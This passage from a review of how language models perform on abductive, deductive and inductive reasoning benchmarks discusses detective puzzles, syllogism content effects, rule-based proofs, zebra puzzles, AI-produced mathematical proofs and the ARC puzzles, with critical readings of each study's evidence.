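|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 (*True Detective*) | 191 | 38% | 32–45% |
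| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 (Salimi and colleagues' survey) | 191 | 42.9% | 36–50% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (*AbductionBench*) | 50 | 73.3% | 60–84% |

The average human solve rate is 47%, and the best solvers exceed 80%. These figures come from users of the puzzle site, who presumably enjoy mysteries and have had some practice.

The survey's prompt asked only for the number of the correct option, and in that format models that differ greatly on other tests scored almost the same. GPT-5.4 solved only nine more of the 191 puzzles than GPT-4, and Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, scored 40.8%. The small gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 therefore doesn't show that three years of development achieved little.

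The rise to 73.3% is too large to be a lucky draw of 50 puzzles, because even the bottom of the interval is above the human average. It is harder to say how much of it is due to a better model. *AbductionBench* prints two versions of its prompt for these mysteries, and one includes the useful hint that the obvious reading is usually wrong. Gemini 3.8 Flash also does some reasoning before it replies, even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. Finally, the puzzles come from a public website, so models may have seen some of them in training, as *Watson & Holmes* points out. Separating these effects would require running GPT-5.4 and Gemini on the same puzzles with the same prompt, then repeating the test on new puzzles.

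The subtitle has aged well because it names the models. "Language models cannot solve detective stories" would have been wrong by November 2026.

Detective puzzles also show that skill at selection varies by task, and that choosing is much harder when the clues are scattered through a long text. *AbductionBench* included Jev, a commercial decision system that picks from a list and writes no text. Jev scored 86.7% on ART's two-sentence stories, about the same as many language models, but only 36.0% on the puzzles in *True Detective*.

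### Writing out the reasoning

*AbductionBench* tested eight language models on 50 items from each of the 27 datasets: GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, three sizes of Gemma 4 and three sizes of Qwen 3.5. None was a leading company's best model. For example, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presents Luna as the fast, affordable member of a series whose flagship is Sol. On the 21 datasets that give the model all the evidence at once, the researchers compared direct answers with answers after a chain of thought.

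Chain of thought raised the average score of four models, while the other four scored about the same or slightly lower. Salimi and colleagues conclude that it helps when a model must link several premises and often hurts when it must propose an open-ended hypothesis. For example, it raised Gemma-4-E2B's score on ProofWriter from 15.3% to 52.7%. On Matter to Mechanism, where models must propose mechanisms behind findings in materials research, it lowered GPT-5.6-Luna's score from 76.7% to 64.7%.

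Their rule has exceptions. On the same ProofWriter questions, chain of thought cut the score of Gemma-4-E4B, a larger relative of Gemma-4-E2B, from 39.3% to 17.3%. On UNcommonsense, which is as open-ended as any of the tasks, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 78.7% with or without chain of thought. Grading may also explain some of the losses. If the judge accepts only the reference mechanism, a chain of thought that leads to a different but reasonable one will lower the score.

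Models were generally less accurate when their reasoning chains were longer. On short inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna was right 78.5% of the time when its reasoning took two steps and 53.1% when it took eight. Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy fell from 74.2% at six steps to 47.9% at twelve. The pattern did not hold for every model at the shortest lengths, where Gemma-4-31B's accuracy rose from 18.4% with one step to 78.6% with six.

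Salimi and colleagues note that this relation is only an association, so it doesn't show that thinking longer makes models worse. The models determined how much they wrote, and they probably wrote more when a question was difficult. Measuring the effect of length requires changing it while keeping the questions the same. Arthur did roughly that when he raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B on αNLI, and its accuracy on the hardest questions went up.

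A model's written reasoning may also have little to do with its final answer. On the department-store mystery, GPT-5.6-Luna called Tanner a likely suspect, wrote that it needed to check the security footage, and then named Ed Puckett. Puckett had left the dressing room before the salesman last saw the victim alive.

### Changing an answer and asking for evidence

One dataset in *AbductionBench*, AthenaBench, tests revision. It contains descriptions of cyberattacks, and the task is to name the group responsible. The model received the evidence for each case in four to six instalments and was asked for a name after each one. It could see its earlier answers and all the evidence so far.

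In 78.5% of the 400 runs, the model gave the same name every time. Its first answer was wrong in 326 runs (calculated from the published scores), and it ended with the right one in only seven of these. Changing answers more often did not help by itself. Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 48% of its runs but never ended with the right one.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence. The models may instead have lacked the information about the hacking groups needed to identify the right one from any amount of evidence, in which case keeping the first guess would not have lowered their scores. A run with all the evidence supplied at once would help to decide between the two. Much higher scores on that run would make anchoring the better explanation, but Salimi and colleagues do not report one.

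The researchers also switched off the models' built-in reasoning for this task and the interactive ones, except in Gemini 3.8 Flash, where it cannot be switched off completely and was set to the minimum. The low rate of revision therefore applies to models that answer more or less at once, and gives little indication of what the same models would do with time to reconsider.

In the five interactive datasets, the model selects what information to seek next. Four involve medical diagnosis and one involves faults in cloud computing systems. Scores were low, with a best result of 58.0% on VivaBench, a simulated oral examination in medicine, and 10.0% on the cloud faults. A judging model rated whether each question or action was relevant to the correct answer. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share rated relevant fell from 52% at the start to 25% by the end, and the other models declined too. Some of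 the decline occurs because difficult cases take longer and so account for most of the later steps.

Runs that opened with a relevant question reached the correct diagnosis 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for the rest. This does not prove that a good first question leads to a correct diagnosis, since a model that already rates the right disease as likely is better placed to produce both. The relevance rating may also undervalue careful questioning. A doctor may rightly ask about a symptom to rule out a dangerous alternative, but the question may look irrelevant to someone who already knows the diagnosis.

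Another version of DDXPlus requires the model to question the patient before choosing a diagnosis. Scores ranged from 18% to 44%, far below the 79.75% that GPT-5.4 reached in the survey when it was given the case at the start. Different models took the two tests, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Gemma-4-E2B, one of the smallest models, unexpectedly scored highest at 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22%. With 50 cases each, their intervals (31–58% and 13–35%) overlap. The set-up may partly explain the results, because a keyword search picked the patient's replies from a recorded questionnaire, and a good question in unexpected words could bring back the wrong reply.

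### Hidden faults and simple explanations

Two other benchmarks avoid the problem of marking everyday explanations by using artificial worlds, in which a program can work out the right answer.

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, July 2026) introduced Elenchos, which gives a model a formal system and a second copy whose rules may have been altered. One such system is the lambda calculus, a small set of expression-rewriting rules that can carry out any computation. The model has to probe the copy to find out whether any rules have changed and, if so, which ones. Similarly, if a pocket calculator gives 20 for 2 + 3 × 4, it is clearly faulty, but more tests are needed to tell whether it ignores the order of operations or multiplies incorrectly.

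The frontier and mid-tier models in the study often noticed that the system had changed but struggled to identify how. When several altered rules interacted, the models frequently found only some of them. More reasoning time brought modest gains, though Steiglechner and colleagues call that evidence preliminary. Elenchos is a harder test of seeking evidence than a medical interview in one respect, because knowing which causes are generally common helps little. *AbductionBench* discusses Elenchos but does not include it, so it adds no Elenchos results for newer models.

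InAbHyD, the benchmark in Sun and Saparov's *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), tests whether models can find an explanation that is both valid and as simple as possible. It uses invented categories so that models cannot rely on real-world knowledge. In one example, David and Brian are sorples, every sorple is a dropant, every dropant is a gomper, and Angela is a gomper. All three are rainy. The simplest explanation is that every gomper is rainy. One model gave this answer but added that every dropant is rainy, which already follows.

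The benchmark has three scores. Weak accuracy gives credit for any hypotheses that explain the observations, and strong accuracy only for the simplest set. The third, quality, measures how much work each hypothesis does:

**quality = average number of observations each proposed hypothesis helps to explain ÷ the same average for the simplest set**

If a model merely repeats the observations that David is rainy, Brian is rainy and Angela is rainy, the quality of its answer is 1/3, because each statement accounts for one observation while "every gomper is rainy" accounts for all three.

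The models did well in small worlds. When a question required several hypotheses, adding a second level of categories lowered accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model in the main comparison except GPT-4o. In the largest worlds, with about 47 background facts and 20 observations, all of these models reached at least 20% weak accuracy but rarely found the simplest set of hypotheses.

The first version of the paper, from September 2025, was titled *Language Models Do Not Follow Occam's Razor*. A revised version turns the title into a question and includes results for GPT-5.4. Both GPT-5.4 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, beat Llama 3 70B in worlds of every size, and weak accuracy was often nearly perfect in the smaller ones. Strong accuracy was lower and fell faster as the worlds grew.

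The remaining gap may partly reflect the instructions given to the models. The sample prompts in the paper call for "hypotheses to explain all observations" and do not mention simplicity. When Sun and Saparov checked their quality score against human judgment, they told the judges to prefer the most concise hypothesis. The score agreed with the judges' choice on 79% of questions. Giving the models the same instruction would help show whether they cannot find the simplest explanation or just don't trim a longer one that works.

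## Deduction: syllogisms, rule sets and proofs

Deduction is easier to mark than abduction. A shopper's frustration can have several good explanations, but a conclusion either follows from its premises or does not, and a program can often check which. Researchers can generate thousands of new deduction problems and set their difficulty in advance. Even so, findings about deduction have dated quickly. In 2022, GPT-3 went wrong in proofs about invented creatures that were only a few steps long. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted a hypothesis that complexity theorists had built on since 1999.

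### When belief and logic disagree

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give these two examples of syllogisms:

- All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk.
- All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid because anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept that whales walk. Its conclusion is false only because its first premise is false. The second argument is invalid even though its premises and conclusion are all true. If roses are replaced with horses, the premises stay true, since horses need water too, but the conclusion becomes false.

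People often get such cases wrong. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. Psychologists call this a content effect. People reason better when their beliefs support the logically correct answer and worse when their beliefs conflict with it.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, looked for the same effect in language models. They wrote new problems, so that the models could not have seen them in training, and gave them to both people and models. A later version of the paper covers Chinchilla, GPT-3.5 and three versions of PaLM 2. People and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic agreed. Most of their mistakes came from accepting an argument because its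 conclusion sounded right, and the syllogisms that people found hard tended to be hard for the models too.

The size of the effect depended on the task. The easiest was to say what follows "if puddles are bigger than seas", and there the researchers detected no effect on accuracy in people or models. In the hardest, the Wason selection task, four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, one must turn over the D and the 7, but most people choose the D and the 3. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show drinks and ages. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules, and they generally scored higher than the human participants.

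Critics had taken inconsistency on abstract problems as a sign that language models lack something essential to reasoning. People show the same inconsistency, which weakens that argument. The errors can still do harm, for example if a model that checks contracts accepts a clause because it sounds familiar.

Content effects also vary between models. *Disentangling Logic* (Hua, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same logical templates written as stories from 12 subject areas and with bare variables such as A and B. The stronger models, including GPT-4o, tended to do better with the variables, while the smaller ones did better with the stories.

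In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues published results for 14 newer models, several of them reasoning models. They started with 40 syllogisms and made three variants of each by reversing the premises, substituting invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons", or doing both. Each model judged all 160 syllogisms under four prompts and three randomness settings. The table shows average accuracy for seven of the models and the share of valid syllogisms that each accepted.

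| Model | Belief agrees with logic | Belief conflicts with logic | Valid syllogisms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.2% | 98.4% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99.7% | 91.8% | 91.6% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 86.3% | 58.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 85.3% | 53.6% | 46.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 61.7% | 75.4% | 93.1% |

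The content effect has almost disappeared for the top three models on arguments this short. GPT-OSS-20B is a small model by current standards, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

The large gaps lower down are harder to interpret. Half the syllogisms use invented words, and Poddar and colleagues classed conclusions containing these words as unbelievable. Their published counts imply that 58 of the 78 syllogisms where belief and logic conflict are valid, compared with only 18 of the 82 where they agree. A model that rejected every argument without reading it would therefore show a large apparent content effect without being influenced by belief, scoring 78% when belief and logic agree and 26% when they conflict.

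Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking comes close to this. It accepted fewer than half of the valid syllogisms and almost none of the invalid ones. If those rates had been the same whatever the content, it would have scored about 87% and 57%, almost exactly its actual scores. The same calculation for Llama 3.3 70B gives a gap of 23 points, but the actual gap was 32, so belief probably affected its answers. Gemma's apparent preference for unbelievable conclusions comes from accepting too many arguments of every kind.

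The study also concludes that the models have difficulty judging plausibility, which its data do not support. This conclusion comes from marking each answer again by whether the syllogism's conclusion is believable, which gives the best models a score of about 52%. But the models were asked only whether the conclusion follows, and a perfect logician answering that question would match the believability key on 82 of the 160 syllogisms, or 51%.

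To learn whether and how models keep logic and belief apart, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025) traced which parts of several models are active when the models complete a syllogism. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), one stage suppresses the middle term, which links the premises and must drop out of the conclusion ("mammals" in the whale example), and other stages pass the remaining information along. This mechanism works whatever the terms mean, but *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes it as entangled with world knowledge, which leaves it prone to content effects.

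Both of those papers are entries in a 2026 competition on syllogisms, which scored systems by

**score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))**

A system's score equals its accuracy if it shows no content effect, and any content effect lowers the score. The UFAL-CUNI entry uses a language model to translate each sentence into logical notation and Prover9, a conventional theorem-proving program, to decide whether the argument is valid. The entry is a sensible way to build a reliable tool, but its score measures the model's translation and Prover9's deduction, so it is weak evidence of whether the model can reason without being swayed by its beliefs.

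### Small worlds of rules

Syllogisms have only two premises. To study longer deductions, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated small sets of facts and rules in simple English. Their first dataset was RuleTaker, from *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020). An example in its style would be:

- Anne is kind. Anne is young. Bob is kind.
- If someone is kind and young, then they are quiet.
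- If someone is quiet, then they are green.
- Is Anne green?

Anne is kind and young, so she is quiet, and because she is quiet, she is green. Reaching this answer takes two steps. Nothing in real life connects quietness with being green, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

Bob is a different case, because nothing says that he is young. RuleTaker treats whatever one cannot prove as false, so "Bob is green" is false. ProofWriter, a successor from 2021, also has a version in which the right answer is "unknown". It provides proofs as well as answers, so a model can learn to write out the steps that led to its conclusion. (Salimi and colleagues used a version of ProofWriter to test abduction.)

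In early work, Clark and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a BERT-type network, and it answered about 99% of the questions correctly. It still scored above 95% on questions that needed substantially longer chains of reasoning than any it had trained on. The network appeared to have learned to apply rules, and the paper's title reflects that interpretation.

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) showed why such a score is weak evidence for it. The researchers used an even simpler language, with facts, if-then rules and no negation, and generated problems in it by two methods. One method picked facts and rules at random, then worked out which statements were true. The other first chose which statements would be true, then picked facts and rules to fit. Both methods can produce any problem in the language, but each produces some kinds more often than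 others.

BERT trained on problems generated by one method was almost perfect on new problems from that method but failed on problems from the other. The rules of inference were identical in both, so a network that had learned to apply them would have done equally well on either set.

Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to statistical shortcuts, such as counting the rules. In a language without negation, an extra rule can make more statements provable but never fewer. The answer is therefore "true" more often in problems with many rules, and a network can gain accuracy by counting them. If a network relied on that count, adding ten rules about cats to the example above would make it more confident that Bob was green.

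Balancing the training problems can stop the count from predicting the answer, but many other features also predict it, alone or in combination. These features arise from the logic itself rather than from careless question-writing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that removing them all at once is infeasible.

The "paradox" in the title is that BERT could have solved the problems properly. The researchers proved that some setting of its parameters carries out the correct procedure, but training did not find that setting because a shortcut worked almost as well on the training data. The experiment shows that one way of learning failed, but it does not prove that networks of this kind cannot deduce.

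It is unclear how much of this applies to current models. BERT in this study learned the task from a single narrow source of problems, whereas current models have been trained on many kinds of proofs, programs and arguments, and usually take the test without further training on it. Hua and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in somewhat newer models. They fine-tuned models ranging from a small Qwen to GPT-3.5 on logic problems, and training on abstract problems carried over to new subjects less well than training on problems set in stories. Whatever the model's date, high accuracy on problems from one generator supports a performance claim about that generator's problems, and researchers who want to make a process claim need to change the generator.

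### Valid steps in the wrong direction

A model that writes out its reasoning gives researchers more to check than a final answer. PrOntoQA, which Saparov and He introduced in 2022, makes use of this. Its problems follow so strict a pattern that a program can turn each sentence of a model's chain of thought back into logic and judge it separately. One could read:

- Every wumpus is a tumpus. Every wumpus is shy. Every tumpus is a zumpus. Every zumpus is orange.
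- Fae is a wumpus. True or false: Fae is orange.

The proof runs from wumpus to tumpus to zumpus to orange. "Fae is shy" also follows from the first facts, but it doesn't help complete the proof. To solve the problem, a model must make valid steps and choose the useful one when several are available.

Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and its instruction-following successor InstructGPT. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, the models could carry out individual deduction steps correctly but struggled when they had to explore several valid paths. A model would take a valid step away from the goal and often fail to return to a path that led to it.

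A model can fail to finish a proof even when every step it takes is valid. Suppose a proof has five forks, and a model takes the useful path 90% of the time at each and never backtracks. It will finish only about 59% of such proofs (0.9⁵), though a grader who checked each step might find no errors.

This finding was much more informative than a low score because it located the weakness in planning. It also suggested that models might do better with training that rewards useful steps and with room to back out of a dead end. Reasoning models now often check earlier steps and change course. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) applies the same distinction. A conventional solver checks whether each deduction is valid, whether it contradicts the clues, and whether it adds anything new. A step such as "Fae is a wumpus, so Fae is a wumpus" is valid, but it would earn nothing for novelty.

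The finding still holds for GPT-3, but the proofs of 2026 show that it no longer holds for language models in general.

### Logic puzzles with a growing search space

A zebra puzzle gives a row of houses and a list of clues, and the solver has to work out who lives where, what they drink, and so on. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, generated 1,000 of them, 40 for each grid from two houses with two attributes up to six with six. One of the smaller puzzles has Arnold, Eric and Peter in three houses, three drinks (milk, water and tea), three hobbies (cooking, gardening and photography) and six clues:

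1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has someone on the left, so cannot be in the first house, and clue 6 rules out the second. Eric is therefore in the third house and the cook is in the second. Arnold must also be in the second, so Peter is in the first and drinks tea. The photographer is not in the first house and is not the cook, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

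The number of ways to fill a grid with N houses and M attributes is

**(N!)^M**

where N! means 1 × 2 × … × N. For the puzzle above, it is 6 × 6 × 6, or 216. For six houses and six attributes, it is about 140,000 trillion. Lin and colleagues also measured difficulty by running Z3, a conventional solver, and counting how often it hit a contradiction and had to backtrack.

The models saw one worked example and then had to fill in each grid. A single wrong cell made the whole puzzle wrong.

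| Model | Small (320 puzzles) | Medium (280) | Large (200) | Extra large (200) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 80.0% | 19.6% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 31.7% |

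(Lin and colleagues ran o1 three times and took the best result, which flatters it a little.)

Every model did worse as the search space grew, which the researchers called the "curse of complexity". Among ordinary models, larger ones did better only on the easier puzzles. The two reasoning models, o1 and R1, did far better than the ordinary models. The earlier o1-preview wrote about 5,300 hidden reasoning tokens per puzzle, while GPT-4o wrote about 540 visible ones.

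Lin and colleagues also gave GPT-4o 128 attempts at each puzzle. At least one attempt was right on 69.1% of puzzles, more than twice its score with a single attempt. But reaching that score requires someone who already knows the answer to pick out the right attempt. When the researchers chose by majority vote instead, the score was 37.6%. GPT-4o could often produce a correct solution but could not reliably identify it. Asking it to check its own work raised its score by barely a point.

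According to the abstract, the limitation persists with larger models and more computation, "suggesting inherent constraints in current LLM reasoning capabilities". The body of the paper, however, attributes part of the shortfall to too little computation at the time of answering, and recommends training models to reason step by step. The results for o1 and R1 favour the explanation in the body. The best ordinary model scores 36% on the test and a reasoning model scores 81%, so the test is poor evidence of a constraint inherent in language models.

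The paper appeared in February 2025. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) reports that the best score on the official leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, from the 31 January 2025 version of o3-mini at its high reasoning setting. That score isn't broken down by puzzle size, but it means o3-mini missed 83 puzzles. Even if all 83 were among the 200 extra-large ones, it solved 117 of those. Its accuracy on them was therefore at least 58.5%, compared with 42.5% for o1, so accuracy on the largest puzzles had already risen considerably by about the time the paper came out.

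The leaderboard has become a poor guide. By June, its top model was almost a year and a half old and much stronger models existed, so 91.7% is a minimum for what models can do. In September 2026, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* still cited the 2025 results to show that such puzzles were "challenging even for strong modern LLMs".

A conventional solver can take over the search here as well. The system in *Logic.py* (2025) had a language model describe each puzzle in a form that a solver could process. It solved 91.4% of the puzzles and beat o1-preview by more than 28 points on the harder ones. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* reports 97.9% for a similar system built on a model with only 24 billion parameters. These scores are the relevant ones for practical tasks such as filling a timetable, but the leaderboard is better evidence of whether language models can search through possibilities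 on their own.

Lin and colleagues note that zebra puzzles of unlimited size are NP-complete, which matters for the proofs of 2026. A solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case, and a quick method for any one of these problems would give a quick method for all of them. We would therefore expect any solver with a limited budget, human or machine, to become less accurate as the grid grows. It is more informative to measure how much the drop in accuracy shifts to larger or smaller grids when the budget or the model changes.

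### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The best-known problem of this type is 3-SAT. It starts with a formula such as

**(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d)**

and asks whether one can make the whole formula true by setting each variable to true or false. Here, setting a and c to true will do. With n variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than this. According to their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is some number c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn). The number might be small, but the exponent has to grow in proportion to the number of variables.

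In October 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had proved this false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The proof gives an algorithm for formulas with n variables and m clauses that takes time

**(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)**

where O hides constant factors. The part to look at is log log n / √log n, which multiplies n in the exponent. It shrinks towards zero as n grows. Whatever value of c someone proposes, the algorithm therefore beats 2^(cn) once n is large enough, and ETH fails. A stronger version of the hypothesis, known as SETH, fails with it.

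The factor shrinks very slowly. It is still about 0.97 for a formula with a million variables, ignoring the constants and taking logarithms to base 2. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard practical method, which Z3 also uses. The result changes what theorists know about the limits of computation, but it doesn't help solve zebra puzzles.

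The announcement came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound that still refutes the hypothesis. The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Szeider checked this and found that it does. Anthropic released its own paper on the refutation, and within days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs.

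Many theorems have the form "if ETH is true, then some other problem is hard". Fortnow points out that these other problems may be hard even if ETH is false. Concluding that they are not hard would be a fallacy of the same family as the one about the roses, because "if P then Q" and "not P" do not imply "not Q".

### Hundreds of other proofs

The refutation was one of many results. On 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central question about how well algorithms can approximate solutions. In *Open No More* (2026), Fortnow called this potentially more progress in theoretical computer science in a day than in the previous three decades. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

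In mid-2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made headlines by winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) contrasts that result with later progress and judges that frontier systems have since become superhuman at solving open problems. Within a few months, AIs, or people with heavy help from AI, solved dozens of them. A large search can sometimes find counterexamples, but these made up only 78 (21%) of the 372 October results from OpenAI's model, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

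These proofs are unusually strong evidence of ability. Contamination cannot explain them, because nobody had solved the problems before, and neither can blind guessing, because a proof must be right at every step to pass the checker.

They refute the broad claims of inability. Systems built on language models can sustain deductions much longer than any in RuleTaker or PrOntoQA, and they can choose useful steps among an enormous number of valid ones, which GPT-3 could not do. If *ZebraLogic*'s "inherent constraints" meant that such models could not manage complex deduction, that claim is wrong too. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that computer science was "a long way" from an AI that could fill in and verify the details of his informal proofs. Four years later, he admits he had not imagined that models would find the proofs themselves. He no longer predicts what AI will prove next, except that he believes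 P versus NP, which asks whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

BERT learned shortcuts, and GPT-4o solved one in 200 extra-large zebra puzzles. These older measurements still hold for those models, but they no longer support conclusions about language models in general.

### Reliability and method

Published proofs don't show how often a model failed. Leech and colleagues point out that the 372 results OpenAI released in October cover only a little over 9% of the roughly 4,000 problems the model had attempted. OpenAI counted 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Within four days, it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level.

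The 9% comes from problems that had defeated specialists, so it is not an error rate for deduction in general. A mathematician who solved one in eleven of them would be exceptional. But the figure does show that the successes reveal little about a typical attempt. In the ZebraLogic experiment, GPT-4o was unreliable on a single attempt but looked much better when someone could pick out the correct solution from 128 attempts. In mathematics, Lean can be used to identify correct solutions, but only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Outside mathematics, there is often no comparable tool.

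Suppose a benefits office wants a model to apply its rules to claims. The rules are in ordinary English, the facts of a case are incomplete, and no program can confirm the decision. The office needs to know how often the model errs on such cases in one attempt, using the office's own prompt. The syllogism results are partly relevant, and they suggest that the error rate depends heavily on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro misjudged about one argument in 140, while Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking misjudged more than one in four. Neither figure covers long rulebooks or missing facts.

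Content effects also remain an open question for longer arguments. Near-perfect scores on two-premise syllogisms leave little room for an effect of belief to show, as did the 2022 models' scores on easy comparisons of puddles and seas. Lampinen and colleagues found the effect on problems where the logic was hard. To test whether current models still show it, researchers would need problems hard enough to produce errors, each with a believable and an unbelievable version.

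The proofs are limited evidence of how the model found them. A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, and readers can follow its deductions without knowing how it was produced. The model may have tried many routes and discarded most, adapted a technique from a neighbouring field, or done something that nobody has yet described. OpenAI published its prompts and compressed summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI's description of these summaries as "reasoning traces".

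## Induction: the ARC puzzles

Induction means inferring a general rule from examples. A single new example can disprove a rule inferred this way, whereas a valid proof stays valid. The best-known tests of induction in AI are the ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few examples of a rule that a person invented and has to apply it to a new case. There have been three versions since 2019, and the best models now score above 95% on all of them. Reaching that score on the newest version took about six months. One model scored 62.7% or 99.9% on that version, depending on the software around the model.

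### A rule from a few grids

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of colored grids, each with an input and an output, and one more input whose output is missing. Suppose every input shows green outlines on a black background. The outputs are the same, except that the black cells inside closed outlines have turned yellow. Outlines with a gap are still empty. The solver infers the rule "fill closed outlines with yellow" and draws the missing output.

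The examples never prove the rule, because other rules can fit them too. If the closed outline were also the largest one in every example, "fill the largest outline" would fit just as well, and a solver who chose that rule would fail on a grid with two closed outlines. Designers therefore need examples that make one rule much more natural than its rivals. They draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the fact that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside, and leave out language and facts about the world.

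The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills rather than by how well it performs one task. A program can become superhuman at Go through a huge amount of practice, but we learn little from that about how it would handle a game it has never seen. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, explains how the puzzles follow from his proposal. Each task has its own rule, so a solver can't have memorized the answer, and provides only a handful of examples, too few for ordinary statistical learning.

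Scoring covers only the finished grid, so a solver can get full credit with a rule the designer did not intend.

### From 20% to saturation

In 2020, 913 teams entered the first ARC competition. The winner solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and most of the leading systems worked this way for the next three years.

Language models grew enormously during that time, but base models continued to do badly. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this was still true of the latest base models in March 2026. The paper's explanation is that these models can only recall patterns from their training data and interpolate between them. Low scores can't establish that, but they show that more pretraining was not enough for this test.

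Two other changes helped much more. In 2024, the leading competition entries used test-time training, which trains a model further on the examples in the task it is about to answer. One entry reached 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

Those scores came from a preview of o3 that OpenAI never sold. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports OpenAI's statement that the preview's training data included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The o3 that customers could use was not trained directly on ARC and had less computation available when answering. ARC Prize scored the preview on hidden tasks, so it had not seen the answers, but its training on similar puzzles makes the result weaker evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

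ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that involve more steps. People take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about five minutes on an average ARC-AGI-2 task. The table shows progress on both.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner, program search | about 20% | – |
| 2024 | Competition entry, test-time training | 53.5% | – |
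| December 2024 | o3 preview | 75.7–87.5% | – |
| November 2025 | Competition winner, NVARC | – | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Poetiq | – | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Competition winner, Fields Model | – | 91.25% |

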